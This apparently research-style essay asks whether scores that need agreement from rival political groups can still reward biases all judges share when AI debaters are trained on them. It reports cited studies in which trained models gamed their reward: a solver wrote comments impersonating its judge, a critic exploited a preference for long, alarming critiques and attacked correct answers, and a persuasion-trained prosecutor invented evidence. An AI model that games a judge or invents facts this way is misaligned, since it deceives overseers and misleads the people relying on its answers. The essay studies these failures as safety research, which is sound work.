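There are arguments for and against the idea that political rivals share status quo bias. The scenarios in which people showed the bias, such as deciding whether to change an inherited portfolio, have little to do with politics, so it would be surprising if only Republicans had it. System justification theory, one of the theories that Dong and colleagues review, also holds that people in general are motivated to defend the existing social order, sometimes against the interests of their own group.

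Conservatism is usually defined partly by a preference for tradition and stability, so one would expect conservatives to favor the status quo somewhat more than liberals do on political questions. Resistance to new technology, for example, looks universal but is stronger among conservatives. *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence*, published in 2021, found that more conservative people were more averse to consequential AI. Attitudes to AI may have changed a great deal since then, but at the time, conservative judges would have favored an argument for keeping human decision-makers more than liberal judges would.

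People on the left also defend the status quo when they like it, for instance when someone proposes cutting an existing welfare programme. This makes surveys about actual policies hard to interpret, because they mix a general attachment to existing rules with opinions about those particular rules. A better experiment would describe the same rent law to some judges as the current law and to others as a proposal, then compare how much the description changes ratings on the left and on the right.

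If political rivals share status quo bias, a debater opposing a rent cap would benefit from arguing, "Tenants and landlords have both planned their lives around the present rules. Nobody can be sure what a cap would do, so the city should leave things as they are." In a city that already had a cap, the debater defending it could say almost the same thing. Either debater can tell a sad story, but status quo bias helps only the one who defends the current law. It would therefore favor that side even if both debaters argued equally well.

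### Common enemies and shared prejudices

As an example of an undesirable bridge, Ovadya and Thorburn gave a case where people on the left and right share a prejudice against a minority. Shared hostility to a foreign country could be another. In the early 2020s, for example, American polls regularly found that most Republicans and most Democrats had an unfavourable view of China.

Poll results like these pass the first part of the test, because pollsters measure each party separately and the answers lean in the same direction. But an unfavourable view isn't necessarily a bias. Someone may have good reasons to dislike what a government does, and those reasons may be relevant in a debate about trade or defence. The dislike becomes a bias when it changes how people rate an argument even though the country is irrelevant to it.

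A debater against a rent cap could try to exploit a shared bias against China by saying, "When a cap makes letting unprofitable, local landlords will sell, and Chinese investors will buy up our homes." If judges on both sides rated this higher than the same argument about Canadian investors, and the two sets of investors differed in no other way, the gap in ratings would reflect that bias. Polls don't measure the size of that gap. A panel of Democrats and Republicans would also be unlikely to include many people from China, who might object to the argument.

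Political rivals within a country often share fewer prejudices than they seem to. In their commentary *Liberals and conservatives can show similarities in negativity bias* (2014), Brandt, Wetherell and Reyna reviewed research on intolerance and concluded that the two sides respond to threatening groups in similar ways. But if each side feels threatened by different groups and is intolerant of them, an argument that insults one of those groups gains support on one side and loses it on the other.

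Averages can hide whether rivals share a bias. Suppose a survey asks people how warmly they feel towards different groups, on a scale from 0 to 100, and two groups both average 35. The left and the right might each have given the first group 35, while the left gave the second group 10 and the right gave it 60. An argument that blamed high rents on the first group could appeal to both sides, but one that blamed the second would appeal mainly to the left, so it would rate lower on a score that requires agreement.

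The timing of a survey matters too. PsyPost's *Are conservatives or progressives more biased?*, a news report on a study of ideological prejudice, describes how conservatives became more prejudiced against progressive groups under Democratic administrations, and progressives became more prejudiced against conservative groups under Republican ones. Both sides resented whoever was in power, so over a long enough period they might look equally prejudiced without ever sharing a target.

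Prejudice against a small minority with no strong link to either party would be the most dangerous case for a cross-group score. Ovadya and Thorburn thought such prejudices likely but didn't measure one. To measure one, researchers would have to show left- and right-leaning judges the same argument with and without the minority in it.

### How strong is the evidence that these biases are shared?

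The evidence that political rivals share a bias is strongest for negativity bias. It appears for both left- and right-leaning newspapers, and the larger physiological and behavioural studies found no consistent link between its strength and ideology. Questionnaires, and 11 of the 19 studies that Dong and colleagues reviewed, suggest that conservatives are somewhat more sensitive to threats or other negative things. Even if they are, both sides would still share much of the bias. The main doubt is how large it is in a debate, because the physiological effect is small and clicking on something is not the same as rating it.

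Status quo bias is well established in the population as a whole, but the main evidence that rival parties share it is that it appears in decisions with no political content. They probably share it to some extent, though perhaps not equally.

There is good reason to think that both parties dislike some of the same countries, but little evidence about how much this distorts how they judge arguments. The case that they share a prejudice against a domestic minority is weaker still, because some hostilities that both sides seem to share have turned out to have opposite targets.

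## What happens when AI debaters are trained to win under such a score?

Training makes a shared bias matter more because it reinforces whatever raises the score. Someone writing about rent caps for a newspaper might tell a sad story if she happens to know one. An AI debater in training writes many arguments, and each round makes it more likely to produce the kinds that scored well. If sad stories score well with judges on both sides, the debater will soon tell one in every debate.

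### The best of 100 arguments

To see the effect in a much simpler procedure, suppose a debater writes 100 arguments and keeps the one with the highest score. Merit, shared bias and lean vary independently across the arguments, each following a normal distribution centred on zero. Merit and shared bias each have a variance of 1 and lean has a variance of 4, so the arguments differ more in which side they please than in how good they are. The panel is large enough to average out random error.

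The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. If only the left-leaning group votes, the score is the sum of merit, shared bias and lean (m + b + ℓ), which has a variance of 6. The winner's expected score is 2.51 × √6, or 6.14. Each part contributes in proportion to its variance, so merit and shared bias contribute 1.02 each and lean contributes 4.09.

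The average of the two groups' ratings is merit plus shared bias (m + b), with a variance of 2. The winner's expected score is now 2.51 × √2, or 3.55, half from merit and half from shared bias. The expected value of each has risen from 1.02 to 1.77.

| Arguments to choose from | Merit (and shared bias) under one group's score | Merit (and shared bias) under the two-group average | Merit if judges had no biases |
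|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 1.02 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 10,000 | 1.57 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

Under the cross-group score, the winning argument is therefore better but also relies more on shared bias. Both effects occur because partisan lean no longer helps an argument win, so the outcome depends only on merit and shared bias.

The minimum and the product would give different totals but the same even split between merit and shared bias, because the ratings contain only the sum of the two, and in this example they vary equally.

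Merit and shared bias may not be equally easy for real debaters to increase. If shared bias had a variance of 4, the winner under the two-group average would have an expected merit of only 1.12 and an expected shared bias of 4.49. Such a variance seems plausible for a debater that can make any story grimmer but has few new facts to find. The normal distribution also puts no limit on merit, but there are only so many good points to make about a rent cap. After a debater has found them, further training can raise its score only through bias.

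### Training for persuasion alone

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to act as prosecutors in historical trials at London's Old Bailey. The prosecutor had a fixed list of evidence and three messages in which to convince an AI juror. Its reward depended almost entirely on how much it raised the juror's stated probability of convicting.

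Training worked very well by that measure. With a juror who started at a 10% probability of convicting, the smaller model's average gain rose from 49 to 86 percentage points. But the model also went from inventing about one fact per trial to inventing more than six.

Wei and colleagues then looked at which tactics were associated with convincing the juror, after adjusting for the strength of each case. Misrepresenting evidence, inventing it and pressing the juror to change his mind had some of the strongest associations. Logical argument was also associated with larger gains. As with m and b, the reward didn't distinguish good reasons from bad ones.

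An invented fact that judges on both sides believe also acts as a shared bias. In the experiment, the models invented more when the juror started out doubtful rather than neutral. A debater under a cross-group score always has to win over some doubtful judges, so it might have more incentive to invent facts than one that only has to please its own side. This is a guess, since the experiment had one AI juror and no opponent.

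Selecting for persuasion can have an advantage over selecting for truth. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) compared debate strategies selected for persuading a judge with strategies selected for leading to the right answer. In 83% of conditions, the persuasive strategies had a smaller gap between performance on training questions and on new ones, which helps when there are few questions to train on. But a small gap only means that performance carries over to new questions, and a trick that works on every judge would carry over too.

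### Biases that both debaters can use

The verdict in a debate depends on the difference between the two sides' scores. Some biases favor a style, such as alarming language, that either debater can adopt. Suppose the case for the rent cap deserves 0.60, the case against it deserves 0.55, and telling a sad story adds 0.20. If only the debater against the cap tells one, that debater wins by 0.75 to 0.60. If both do, the additions cancel and the better case wins by 0.80 to 0.75.

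A debater that gave up its sad story would lose 0.20, while its opponent kept the benefit from its own story. So training should push both debaters towards sad stories, even though the effects cancel out.

The verdict may stay the same, but the arguments get worse. If telling the story uses up words that would have gone to evidence, each argument might lose 0.08 of merit, which would make the scores 0.72 and 0.67. The correct side would still win, but the judges would learn less about rent caps.

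In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind team plans to keep only the first debater's opening answer when people use the model, and to discard the rest of the debate. If that answer used alarming language, readers would not see an equally alarming reply to offset it.

The effects of a style also cancel only if both sides have equally good material for it. Both sides of a debate about rent can find a sad story, but in a debate about longer prison sentences for burglars, the side with the victims' stories may have a lasting advantage.

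### Biases that favour one position

Status quo bias is tied to a position, so only one debater benefits. Suppose the city has no rent cap and judges on both sides add 0.10 to any case for keeping the current law. With both sad stories in place, the debater against the cap wins 0.85 to 0.80, although its case is worse. Swapping the speaking order or having the debaters change sides doesn't help, because the 0.10 stays with the case for the current law.

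More training doesn't remove the advantage either, because both debaters can improve their arguments. If the debaters choose which answer to defend, both may defend the current law, and judges would then never hear the case for the cap. The models that Carro and colleagues tested tended to pick the side the judge was likely to favor, even without training on verdicts.

The effects of a prejudice may cancel if both debaters can blame the disliked group equally easily. But a prejudice can also favor one side, as with the earlier argument about Chinese investors, which works only against the cap.

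### Can the opponent point the bias out?

One could reply that debate already has a remedy, since each debater has a reason to expose the other's tricks. When one tells the story of the evicted tenant, the other can answer that one death is weak evidence about a whole city. If the judges then discount the story, telling it no longer helps a debater win.

Replies could help a lot. In the best-of-100 example, if they halved the effect of shared bias on every rating, the winner's expected merit would rise from 1.77 to 2.24, and the bias left in its score would fall from 1.77 to 0.56.

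But an opponent has as much incentive to attack good points as bad ones. If its replies halve the effect of merit as well, the ranking stays the same. If they halve only the effect of merit, the winner's expected merit falls to 1.12. That argument therefore works only if judges discount bad reasons more than good ones after hearing both sides.

Judges are more likely to deny a bias if they would be embarrassed to have it. A judge may well accept that a sad story swayed her, but she is less likely to accept that she is prejudiced. A debater who tells her she is prejudiced may lose her vote.

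#### Judges who heard both sides

Rahman and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for the reply. Besides debates about COVID-19 claims, they ran sessions in which a single AI adviser argued for one answer, which was wrong about half the time. Judges with mainstream views who started with the right answer gave it up in about 60% of the sessions where the adviser argued for the wrong one. In debates, such judges gave it up only about 13% of the time.

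Final accuracy was 15.2 percentage points higher among mainstream judges with debate than with a single adviser, but only 4.7 points higher among sceptics, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Both groups were still wrong about 30% of the time after a debate. Whether they were wrong about the same claims matters a great deal for a cross-group score, but it can't be determined from each group's accuracy. The debaters were also copies of GPT-4o that nobody had trained to win. They mostly cited conflicting evidence and rarely told stories or appealed to empathy, so the experiment hardly tested whether judges can resist such appeals.

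Rahman and colleagues repeated the debates with AI judges told to imitate the human participants, including their politics and views on COVID-19. These judges were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew whom the judges were imitating, compared with 70.1% for people and 69.8% for GPT-4o without a persona.

That is a good result for accuracy, but the personas didn't bring the AI judges' verdicts on debates closer to those of the people they imitated. The AI and human verdicts matched 66.1% of the time with personas and 67.9% without. GPT-4o ran every persona and also wrote the arguments, so a gap in its knowledge could mislead the whole panel and both debaters at once.

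#### Judges who checked for themselves

Judges may not see through a bias even if they do their own research. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested simple methods for helping people check an AI system's answers. Both with and without the method under test, participants became more confident in the system's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

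The researchers compared methods of oversight, not political groups, so their result doesn't show that rival partisans share this bias. But trust in an AI system's answer has no obvious link to party, and if people on both sides share that trust, a cross-group score won't remove the bias.

Debate may avoid this problem, because a tendency to trust AI favours neither side when both debaters are AI systems. An earlier version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (2025), describes the ideal judge as someone who has no prior opinion and doesn't know which side the model favours. A cross-group panel is only a partial substitute for such judges, because it can't cancel out an opinion that all its members share.

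Recchia and colleagues warn that their null results apply only to the simple methods they tested and say little about oversight in general.

#### Debaters who trained against one judge

Neither of these studies trained a model to win, but *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* did, using difficult maths problems. One Gemini model learned to solve the problems, and a weaker one judged whether its answers were right without seeing the answer key. The reward was the average of eight votes from the same judge model, so any bias of that model affected all eight. This makes the study a useful test of training against a shared bias.

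Without an opponent, the model learned to fool the judge by writing comments in its solutions as if they were the judge's own. By 30% of the way into training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

Adding a critic mostly prevented this. Peak accuracy on new problems was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers. More importantly, accuracy did not fall after the peak. An opponent can therefore protect training from at least some flaws that every vote shares.

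However, the critic learned to exploit the judge's preference for long criticisms. In early experiments, it wrote longer and longer ones until it won almost every debate and accuracy collapsed. The researchers solved this by limiting its criticisms to between 50 and 150 words. Even then, it used bold type and capitals and claimed that solutions contained a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw". In one version, it was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but it learned to attack them anyway because it got no reward for confirming them.

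The researchers had the correct answers, so they saw what went wrong and imposed a rule that stopped the shared bias towards length. If the same thing happened in debates about rent caps, the critic's win rate might look suspicious, but without correct answers to check against, nobody could measure a fall in accuracy.

When the researchers made the judge weaker, it did better if the first debater could reply to the critic. The critic had started to invent quotations from the solution, and the first debater answered with bold type, capitals and accusations. The improvement fits the idea that biases tied to a style can partly offset each other when both sides use them, though the debate itself was poor.

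Another experiment bears more directly on whether a debater can point out a bias. The researchers rewarded the critic for convincing the judge of the truth, whichever side that favoured, but the critic improved only slowly. It could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones when that was its only task, so the difficulty seems to lie in persuading the judge. In the rent debate, likewise, an opponent might know that a sad story is weak evidence and still fail to make the judges discount it.

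Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* imitated training by picking the most successful of several responses, much as in the best-of-100 example. According to the DeepMind paper, adding a critic improved accuracy in this work, but selecting for a more persuasive critic added little. Both results suggest that having an opponent helps more than making that opponent better at winning.

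Maths is also a favourable test, because a critic can often point to the line where a solution goes wrong. The DeepMind researchers expect it to be harder to tell sound arguments from merely plausible ones on questions without a checkable answer.

### Errors that neither side notices

Training also changes which errors remain. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that if developers train an AI system that does safety research on human approval, it learns to avoid the mistakes that reviewers catch, so the remaining mistakes are mostly ones that reviewers miss. The paper adds that more reviewers may not catch them, because human reviewers share biases.

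Suppose a debater's arguments contain 100 errors: 45 that only left-leaning judges would notice, 35 that only right-leaning judges would notice, and 20 that nobody would notice. Suppose also that training removes every error that loses votes. A debater trained on the left-leaning judges' votes would keep 55 errors, and a right-leaning reader could still point out 35 of those. A debater trained to satisfy a panel of both groups would keep only 20, but no one on the panel would object to any of them.

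The second debater is clearly better, with fewer than half as many errors. But its developers would have more trouble finding the errors that remain, because disagreement between the groups is one of the few warning signs they have without an answer key.

Bowkis and colleagues support their claim with an argument rather than an experiment. The argument is strongest if training is thorough, because a briefly trained debater will still make plenty of mistakes that somebody notices. Irving, who helped invent AI debate, co-wrote the paper and has separately proposed a protocol for dealing with systematic human error.

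### Does the score reward vagueness?

A debater could also win over both sides by saying very little. "The city should protect tenants while keeping housing supply healthy" sounds acceptable to almost everyone, because each judge can read a different policy into it. If both groups overrate such statements, they share a bias toward vagueness that training would exploit. When Li and colleagues proposed training AI writers on a predicted Community Notes score, they expected a simple version to settle on a bland, "optimally inoffensive" style.

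Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, looked for this effect and didn't find it. They defined a policy as ambiguous if people disagree about which concrete cases it allows. To measure this at scale, they had a language model invent test cases and judge them while playing a range of people. They applied the measure to statements from four Polis consultations, one about ride-hailing apps in Taiwan and three about climate policy in Austria. They also scored each statement by its approval rate in whichever of two opinion groups approved of it less.

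More ambiguous statements didn't reliably get more support from both groups. In a separate set of AI-written statements on British political questions, when statements were more ambiguous, fewer people agreed strongly and more agreed slightly or stayed neutral, while the share who disagreed hardly changed. Vagueness seemed to make supporters less enthusiastic without winning over opponents.

This is reassuring, because selection only favours a feature that goes with a higher score. But the simulated judgments matched real people's only moderately, with a rank correlation of 0.48 across 20 policies on campus speech. The people who wrote the consultation statements also weren't competing for a reward, so the study can't rule out that a debater in training would find kinds of vagueness that work better than the ones people usually write.

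### The closest thing to a direct test

No published experiment seems to have trained debaters this way. The nearest real case is the AI writer that Miller and colleagues built for Community Notes. One of its two writing models received the extra training, and the system also selects for approval at several later stages. It draws up to three drafts from each model, keeps the one that another model rates most promising, and rejects drafts that seem unlikely to win approval. After submission, it deletes notes whose early ratings look poor.

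All this seems to raise approval, since the system accounted for 41% of proposed notes but 52% of displayed ones. But Miller and colleagues measured success by ratings, so we can't tell from these figures whether the notes became more accurate or better at pleasing both sides.

An AI writer can also do well with both sides without special training. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) compared 1,614 notes from an AI writer that relied on prompts and web searches with notes that people had written on the same posts. On a scale from 0 to 1, left-leaning and neutral raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than the human ones, while right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. Raters tended to describe the AI notes as more neutral and better sourced. Those are good qualities, but neutral wording and respectable-looking links could also make a false note more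 convincing to everyone.

X has since added a feature, described in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026), in which a model drafts a note, contributors rate it and suggest changes, and the model can then replace it with a new version. The system readily replaces an unpopular version but sets a very high bar for changing one that raters have already approved, unless the approved version turns out to be inaccurate. Over many drafts, this favors notes that raters approve of, much as training does, though the suggestions may also correct facts.

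*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) uses an AI judge instead of votes from each side. For half of the training prompts, the judge compares the model's response with a left-leaning and a right-leaning version, and the reward is highest when the judge places the response midway between them. A response midway between the two versions can still contain a mistake that they share.

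X may already be able to run a better test. On a random 10% of posts, the Community Notes writer could also submit a note from a version of Grok without the extra training. Fact-checkers could then compare the two models' notes to see whether training for approval had also raised accuracy. The models' different prompts would complicate the comparison. An experiment on debaters could go further by using questions with known answers and judges from rival groups who share a bias of known size.

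## If every side agrees, what makes it a bias and not the truth?

People look hardest for faults in claims they dislike, so agreement between rivals can be strong evidence. Suppose the debater against the rent cap argues that caps slow new building. Left-leaning judges who want a cap have a motive to find a mistake in it. If they look and still accept the claim, their verdict should count for more than the verdict of the right-leaning judges, who were glad to hear it.

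### How much should agreement change your mind?

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much. Suppose that half of the claims in a set of debates are true, and that each group of judges accepts 80% of the true claims and 20% of the false ones. If one group accepts a claim, the probability that it is true rises from 50% to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2), or 80%. For two groups, the rule becomes

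P(true, if both accept) = P(both accept a true claim) / [P(both accept a true claim) + P(both accept a false claim)]

If the two groups' mistakes are unrelated, both accept 64% of true claims and 4% of false ones, so a claim that both accept is 94% likely to be true.

Agreement between rivals is stronger evidence than that. Suppose every claim suits one side and annoys the other. Each group accepts 95% of the true claims that suit it and 65% of the true claims that don't. It accepts 35% of the false claims that suit it and 5% of the false claims that don't. Each group still accepts 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones overall, but both groups accept 61.75% of true claims and only 1.75% of false ones, so their agreement makes a claim 97% likely to be true. Most of this evidence comes from the side with a reason to object, whose acceptance alone would make the claim 93% likely to be true.

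Now suppose that some claims, true and false alike, come with something that makes everyone accept them, such as a sad story or a shared mistaken belief. If each claim has probability c of having such a common cause, the two rival groups will both accept a fraction c + (1 − c) × 0.6175 of true claims and c + (1 − c) × 0.0175 of false ones.

| Probability of a common cause | One group accepts | Two unrelated groups accept | Two rival groups accept |
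|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 94% | 97% |
| 5% | 77% | 88% | 91% |
| 10% | 75% | 83% | 85% |
| 20% | 70% | 75% | 76% |
| 50% | 60% | 61% | 61% |

Asking a rival group as well as the first raises the probability by 17 percentage points if there is no common cause, but by about one point if there is a 50% chance of one.

Rivals rarely make the same mistake for separate reasons, so a common cause with only a 5% chance of occurring is behind three-quarters of the false claims that both sides accept. Training debaters on a cross-group score would probably raise that chance, since they would learn to include the sad story.

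Adding groups can even make unanimous agreement less convincing. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a common cause makes every group accept a claim whether or not it is true, and the groups' mistakes are otherwise unrelated. If ten groups all accept the claim, it is only 66% likely to be true, compared with 83% if there are two groups and both accept it. Without a common cause, ten groups that each miss a fifth of true claims would all accept a true one only about 11% of the time, so when all ten do agree, a common cause becomes a plausible explanation.

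Hudson (2026), in *Convergence Arguments in the Philosophy of Science*, thinks arguments from agreement have a deeper problem. Their defenders usually assume that, once we take the truth of a claim as given, one test's result doesn't help predict another's. Hudson objects that a scientist could then repeat an experiment with trivial changes and gain more support for the claim each time, almost up to the maximum. He blames this absurd result on ignoring common causes unrelated to the truth, and recommends giving up this kind of argument.

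His diagnosis seems right, but his conclusion goes too far. Two readings from the same miscalibrated scale are not independent even given the true weight, so the independence assumption is false when the same measurement is merely repeated. It may be much closer to true for judges who disagree about most things.

### The intersection of independent lies

Philosophers of science have long argued about the same problem in mathematical models, starting with Levins's *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966). Every model of an animal population simplifies, so a biologist can't easily tell whether a result reflects nature or the simplifications. Levins proposed studying one problem with several models that shared a biological assumption but made different simplifications. If the models gave similar results, he called the result robust, and he summed up the idea as "our truth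 is the intersection of independent lies".

The phrase suits political rivals well. *Socio-ecological webs and sites of sociality* connects it with old advice that left-wing readers of mainstream newspapers should look for the truth where the papers' separate lies intersect.

One of Levins's robust results was that species in an uncertain environment evolve to tolerate a wider range of conditions. He got it from a model with two kinds of habitat and from one with a continuous range of environments. Neither model included genetics, so he checked the result in a third model with a simple genetic system.

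Levins also described two models whose agreement he didn't trust. Both implied that species that can multiply faster have smaller populations on average. But in both models, the number that represented fast growth also made an overcrowded population crash faster, which nobody had intended. In one of them, adding some deaths from outside predators could reverse the result. Levins found the problem by examining the models' assumptions, since he couldn't have seen it from their agreement alone.

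Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober criticized the method in 1993. According to Weisberg's *Robustness Analysis* (2005), they distinguished three situations. A modeller may know that at least one of the models is true, know that all of them are false, or not know either way. Agreement guarantees a true result only if at least one model is true. Levins wanted the method for simplified models, which are all strictly false, and false models might agree because they share a false assumption.

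Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, replied that models are usually partly true. If the part they share implies the same result when combined with each plausible variation in the other parts, then the result depends on the shared part and not on any particular variation. But he added that this strongly supports the result only if we are also confident that the shared part is true.

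Weisberg's defence makes the result itself conditional. His main example is a model of predators and their prey, in which the average number of predators per prey animal is rb/m. The growth rate of the prey is r, the death rate of the predators is m, and b measures how efficiently predators turn food into offspring. A pesticide that harms both species lowers r and raises m, so there are fewer predators per prey animal. Weisberg showed that this still happens in a model where the prey also compete for space or food, and in one where each predator can eat only a limited amount.

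The robust result is therefore that, other things being equal, a general pesticide will favour the prey *if* each population depends on the other in the way these models assume. Weisberg argues that such conditional statements are likely to be true. But to predict what will happen in a real lake, a biologist still has to know that the populations there depend on each other in this way.

Partisan lean varies across a panel of judges, while merit plus shared bias, m + b, stays the same. If an argument scores well with judges on both sides, its appeal doesn't depend on lean, and Levins and Weisberg give good reasons to value that discovery. But their reasons don't show that the common part is all merit.

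### Do the models have to be independent?

In 2010, Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni proposed that the models should differ enough for their simplifying assumptions to be independent, so that getting a result with one assumption doesn't change how likely we think we are to get it with another. In 2021, Margherita Harris objected that models which share a core can't meet this condition, because if the core produces the result once, we should expect it to do so again.

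*Derivational Robustness and Independence* concedes the point but argues that agreement between models can still justify some confidence. If a modeller swaps one simplification for another and the result survives, she learns that the first wasn't needed and can be more confident that the core assumptions are responsible. That modest gain doesn't require independence. To be highly confident, she would need every assumption in the models to be either true or demonstrably irrelevant to the result.

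The philosopher Jonah Schupbach takes a different approach, asking which rival explanations an agreement rules out. Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, illustrates this with the jittery motion that Robert Brown saw in pollen grains suspended in water in 1827. One possible explanation was a sexual drive in the pollen. Checking grains of inorganic material was a much more useful test of this than checking another thousand kinds of pollen would have been. The inorganic grains moved in the same way, which ruled out a sexual drive and made Einstein's later proposal, that water molecules were knocking the grains about, more credible.

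The right's approval of the story of the evicted tenant (argument B) rules out the explanation that the story only pleased the left. It doesn't rule out the possibility that the story upset everyone, because the two groups differ in their politics but not in how easily a death upsets them.

Harris doubts that Schupbach's account works for most models. If several models of an epidemic predict that a measure will end it, the measure's effectiveness alone can't explain why they agree. The models must also be good enough to detect whether the measure works, and not just by luck. She argues that the account fails when the models make incompatible assumptions about the same epidemic, as they often do.

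She makes a similar point about weighing yourself. Your weight explains the number on the scale only if the scale works. In the same way, an argument's merit explains the judges' approval only if they can recognize merit. Anyone who infers merit from the judges' agreement assumes they can recognize it, and that assumption may be false if they share a bias.

The latest exchange is about whether agreement between models is evidence at all. McLoone, Orzack and Sober argued in 2025 that accounts which treat it as evidence rely on learning tautologies. A model's results follow logically from its assumptions, and standard probability theory describes an ideal reasoner who already knows all of logic, so such a reasoner would learn nothing from deriving another result.

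Lehtinen (2026), in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness*, replies that real modellers don't know in advance what their models imply. The first predator–prey models assumed that prey can't hide, and modellers later discovered that the pesticide result also holds when they can. He proposes that deriving a result from a new set of assumptions should raise confidence in the assumptions that remain, while deriving it without an assumption should lower confidence that this assumption matters. But he accepts that a false assumption shared by all the models could still be responsible for the result, and says the support may never be very strong.

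The objection about tautologies has little force against a panel of people. Nobody can deduce how a right-leaning judge will rate an argument, so each rating is a new observation. Lehtinen's concession about shared falsehoods does apply to a panel, and it is more worrying for judges than for models. A modeller can write down most of what her models assume and look for a suspicious common element, as Levins did, but judges can't list everything that influenced their ratings.

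### When all the critics share an assumption

Feminist philosophers of science encountered this problem in research communities whose members shared sexist assumptions and didn't notice them in one another's work. Harding (1993), in *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology*, argues that using the usual methods more carefully wouldn't have been enough, because they can catch one scientist's prejudice but are too weak to find and remove values that nearly the whole community shares. She thinks that when research does challenge such a value, it does so by luck.

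Harding's remedy is to start inquiry from the lives of marginalized people. She takes an example from the sociologist Dorothy Smith. When women do the cooking, cleaning and childcare, men in powerful positions are free for abstract work, and the better the women do these tasks, the more the men see them as natural rather than as work. A researcher who starts from the women's lives will ask why this work falls to them and what would happen to the economy without it. Harding says that anyone, including men, can start there, and that doing so doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

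In *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science*, Longino puts more trust in criticism between people with different points of view. She says a community must have public places for criticism, change its beliefs in response to that criticism, have public standards that critics can appeal to, and give its members equal intellectual authority. The last condition means that a consensus doesn't count as knowledge if the community reached it by excluding dissenting perspectives. Longino thinks that if a community meets all four conditions, no assumption will dominate just because it is common or invisible.

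By this standard, a cross-group score is a rather limited form of criticism, because it combines separate ratings without requiring the judges to explain them, answer one another or change their minds.

Harding and Longino would respond differently if the available critics all shared an assumption. Suppose everyone on the rent panel lives in the city, and both sides assume that housing policy should serve current residents. Longino's conditions imply that the panel lacks a relevant perspective, so its consensus doesn't yet qualify as knowledge. The organizer should bring in people who want to move to the city and take their criticism seriously. If the organizer can't find anyone who questions the assumption, her conditions require little more.

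Under Harding's approach, the researchers could ask for themselves how the cap looks to someone who sleeps on a friend's sofa and has no lease for it to protect. This helps when the right critic is absent or afraid to speak. But they have to know whose lives to start from, and researchers who share the panel's assumptions may choose badly. Longino avoids ranking social positions in this way, although somebody still has to decide which perspectives are relevant.

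Both approaches might well expose a prejudice against a minority, the case that worried Ovadya and Thorburn, because members of that minority have reason to notice it. They seem less promising against negativity bias, because there is no obvious group, marginalized or otherwise, that sad stories don't affect.

### Can a consensus about values be biased?

One might object that if no fact settles how much a tenant's security should weigh against an owner's freedom, the groups can't be wrong about it, so whatever they all accept can't be a bias.

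People who believe in moral facts will reject the premise. But even without moral facts, the objection has the awkward consequence that a view can become a prejudice without itself changing. Suppose every group in a city once agreed that landlords could turn away tenants of a certain religion. If universal agreement rules out bias, that view became a prejudice only when some group began to object.

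We can also call a shared reaction a bias without appealing to moral facts. One way is to ask whether the judges would stand by it. Suppose judges on both sides rate argument B highly, then realize that a photograph of the dead tenant's cat moved them most. Many would say the photograph shouldn't have affected their view of rent caps, so by their own standards it distorted their ratings.

Reflection doesn't always improve a judgment, though. A judge might disown her sympathy for the tenant because it embarrasses her, even though it was a reasonable response to a real harm. Other judges might think about the photograph and stand by their ratings.

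Judges can also contradict themselves. Suppose a panel favours keeping rents uncapped in a city without a cap, and favours keeping the cap in an otherwise identical city that has one. The expense and disruption of changing the law might justify both verdicts. If the judges agree that these are trivial and can't name any other relevant difference, at least one verdict has to change. The inconsistency can reveal a bias, but it doesn't show which verdict is wrong.

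A third problem is that the people who would object may not be on the panel. Left- and right-leaning residents might all agree that newcomers should wait ten years before the cap protects them. Newcomers would probably disagree, so the consensus may exist only because nobody asked them. Longino wrote her condition about excluded perspectives for science, but it seems at least as reasonable for decisions about whose interests count. The condition is hard to apply to people who can't take part, such as small children who will one day be tenants.

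These replies still allow the word "bias" to be misused. Suppose both sides feel that a family who have lived on a street for forty years have some claim to stay there, and a critic calls this status quo bias. He may have found an inconsistency in the judges' views. Or he may care less than they do about roots in a neighbourhood, and more about letting people move to where the jobs are. In that case, calling their view a bias makes his disagreement sound like a measurement. To say that a shared bias adds 0.25 to a rating, he first has to say what the rating should have been, and on a question of value he may be basing that on his own preferences.

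Longino's work gives some support to this suspicion, because she doubts that even the usual standards for choosing between scientific theories are neutral. Philosophers often favour a theory that fits with what scientists already accept. Some feminist researchers instead value novelty, because they think the accepted theories were developed in a science that excluded women and often treated male superiority as natural. If researchers can't agree on a neutral standard for theories about biology, a critic should be cautious about claiming to have one for rent caps.

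A critic's values don't make the accusation false, however. Harding points out that openly political research has exposed distortions in supposedly neutral work. But the critic needs evidence that the judges would recognize, such as a reaction they disown, two similar cases they treated differently, or an affected group that had no say. Suppose the judges have thought about their attachment to old neighbourhoods and apply it consistently, and newcomers who took part in the discussion share it. The critic can still argue that they are wrong to value old neighbourhoods so highly, but has no grounds for subtracting that attachment from their ratings as a bias.

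## What can reveal or remove a bias that every judge shares?

Suppose the judges on the rent panel agree that a sad story shouldn't sway them, which is a good reason to call its effect a bias. Removing that bias still requires an outside check, meaning information about merit that doesn't come from the ratings, because the ratings alone can't separate bias from merit. Argument B, the story of the evicted tenant, averages 0.70 but merits a rating of 0.45, while argument A averages 0.60 and merits 0.60. Lowering B's average by more than 0.10 and leaving A's unchanged would therefore put A, the better argument, first.

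### Answers that someone can check

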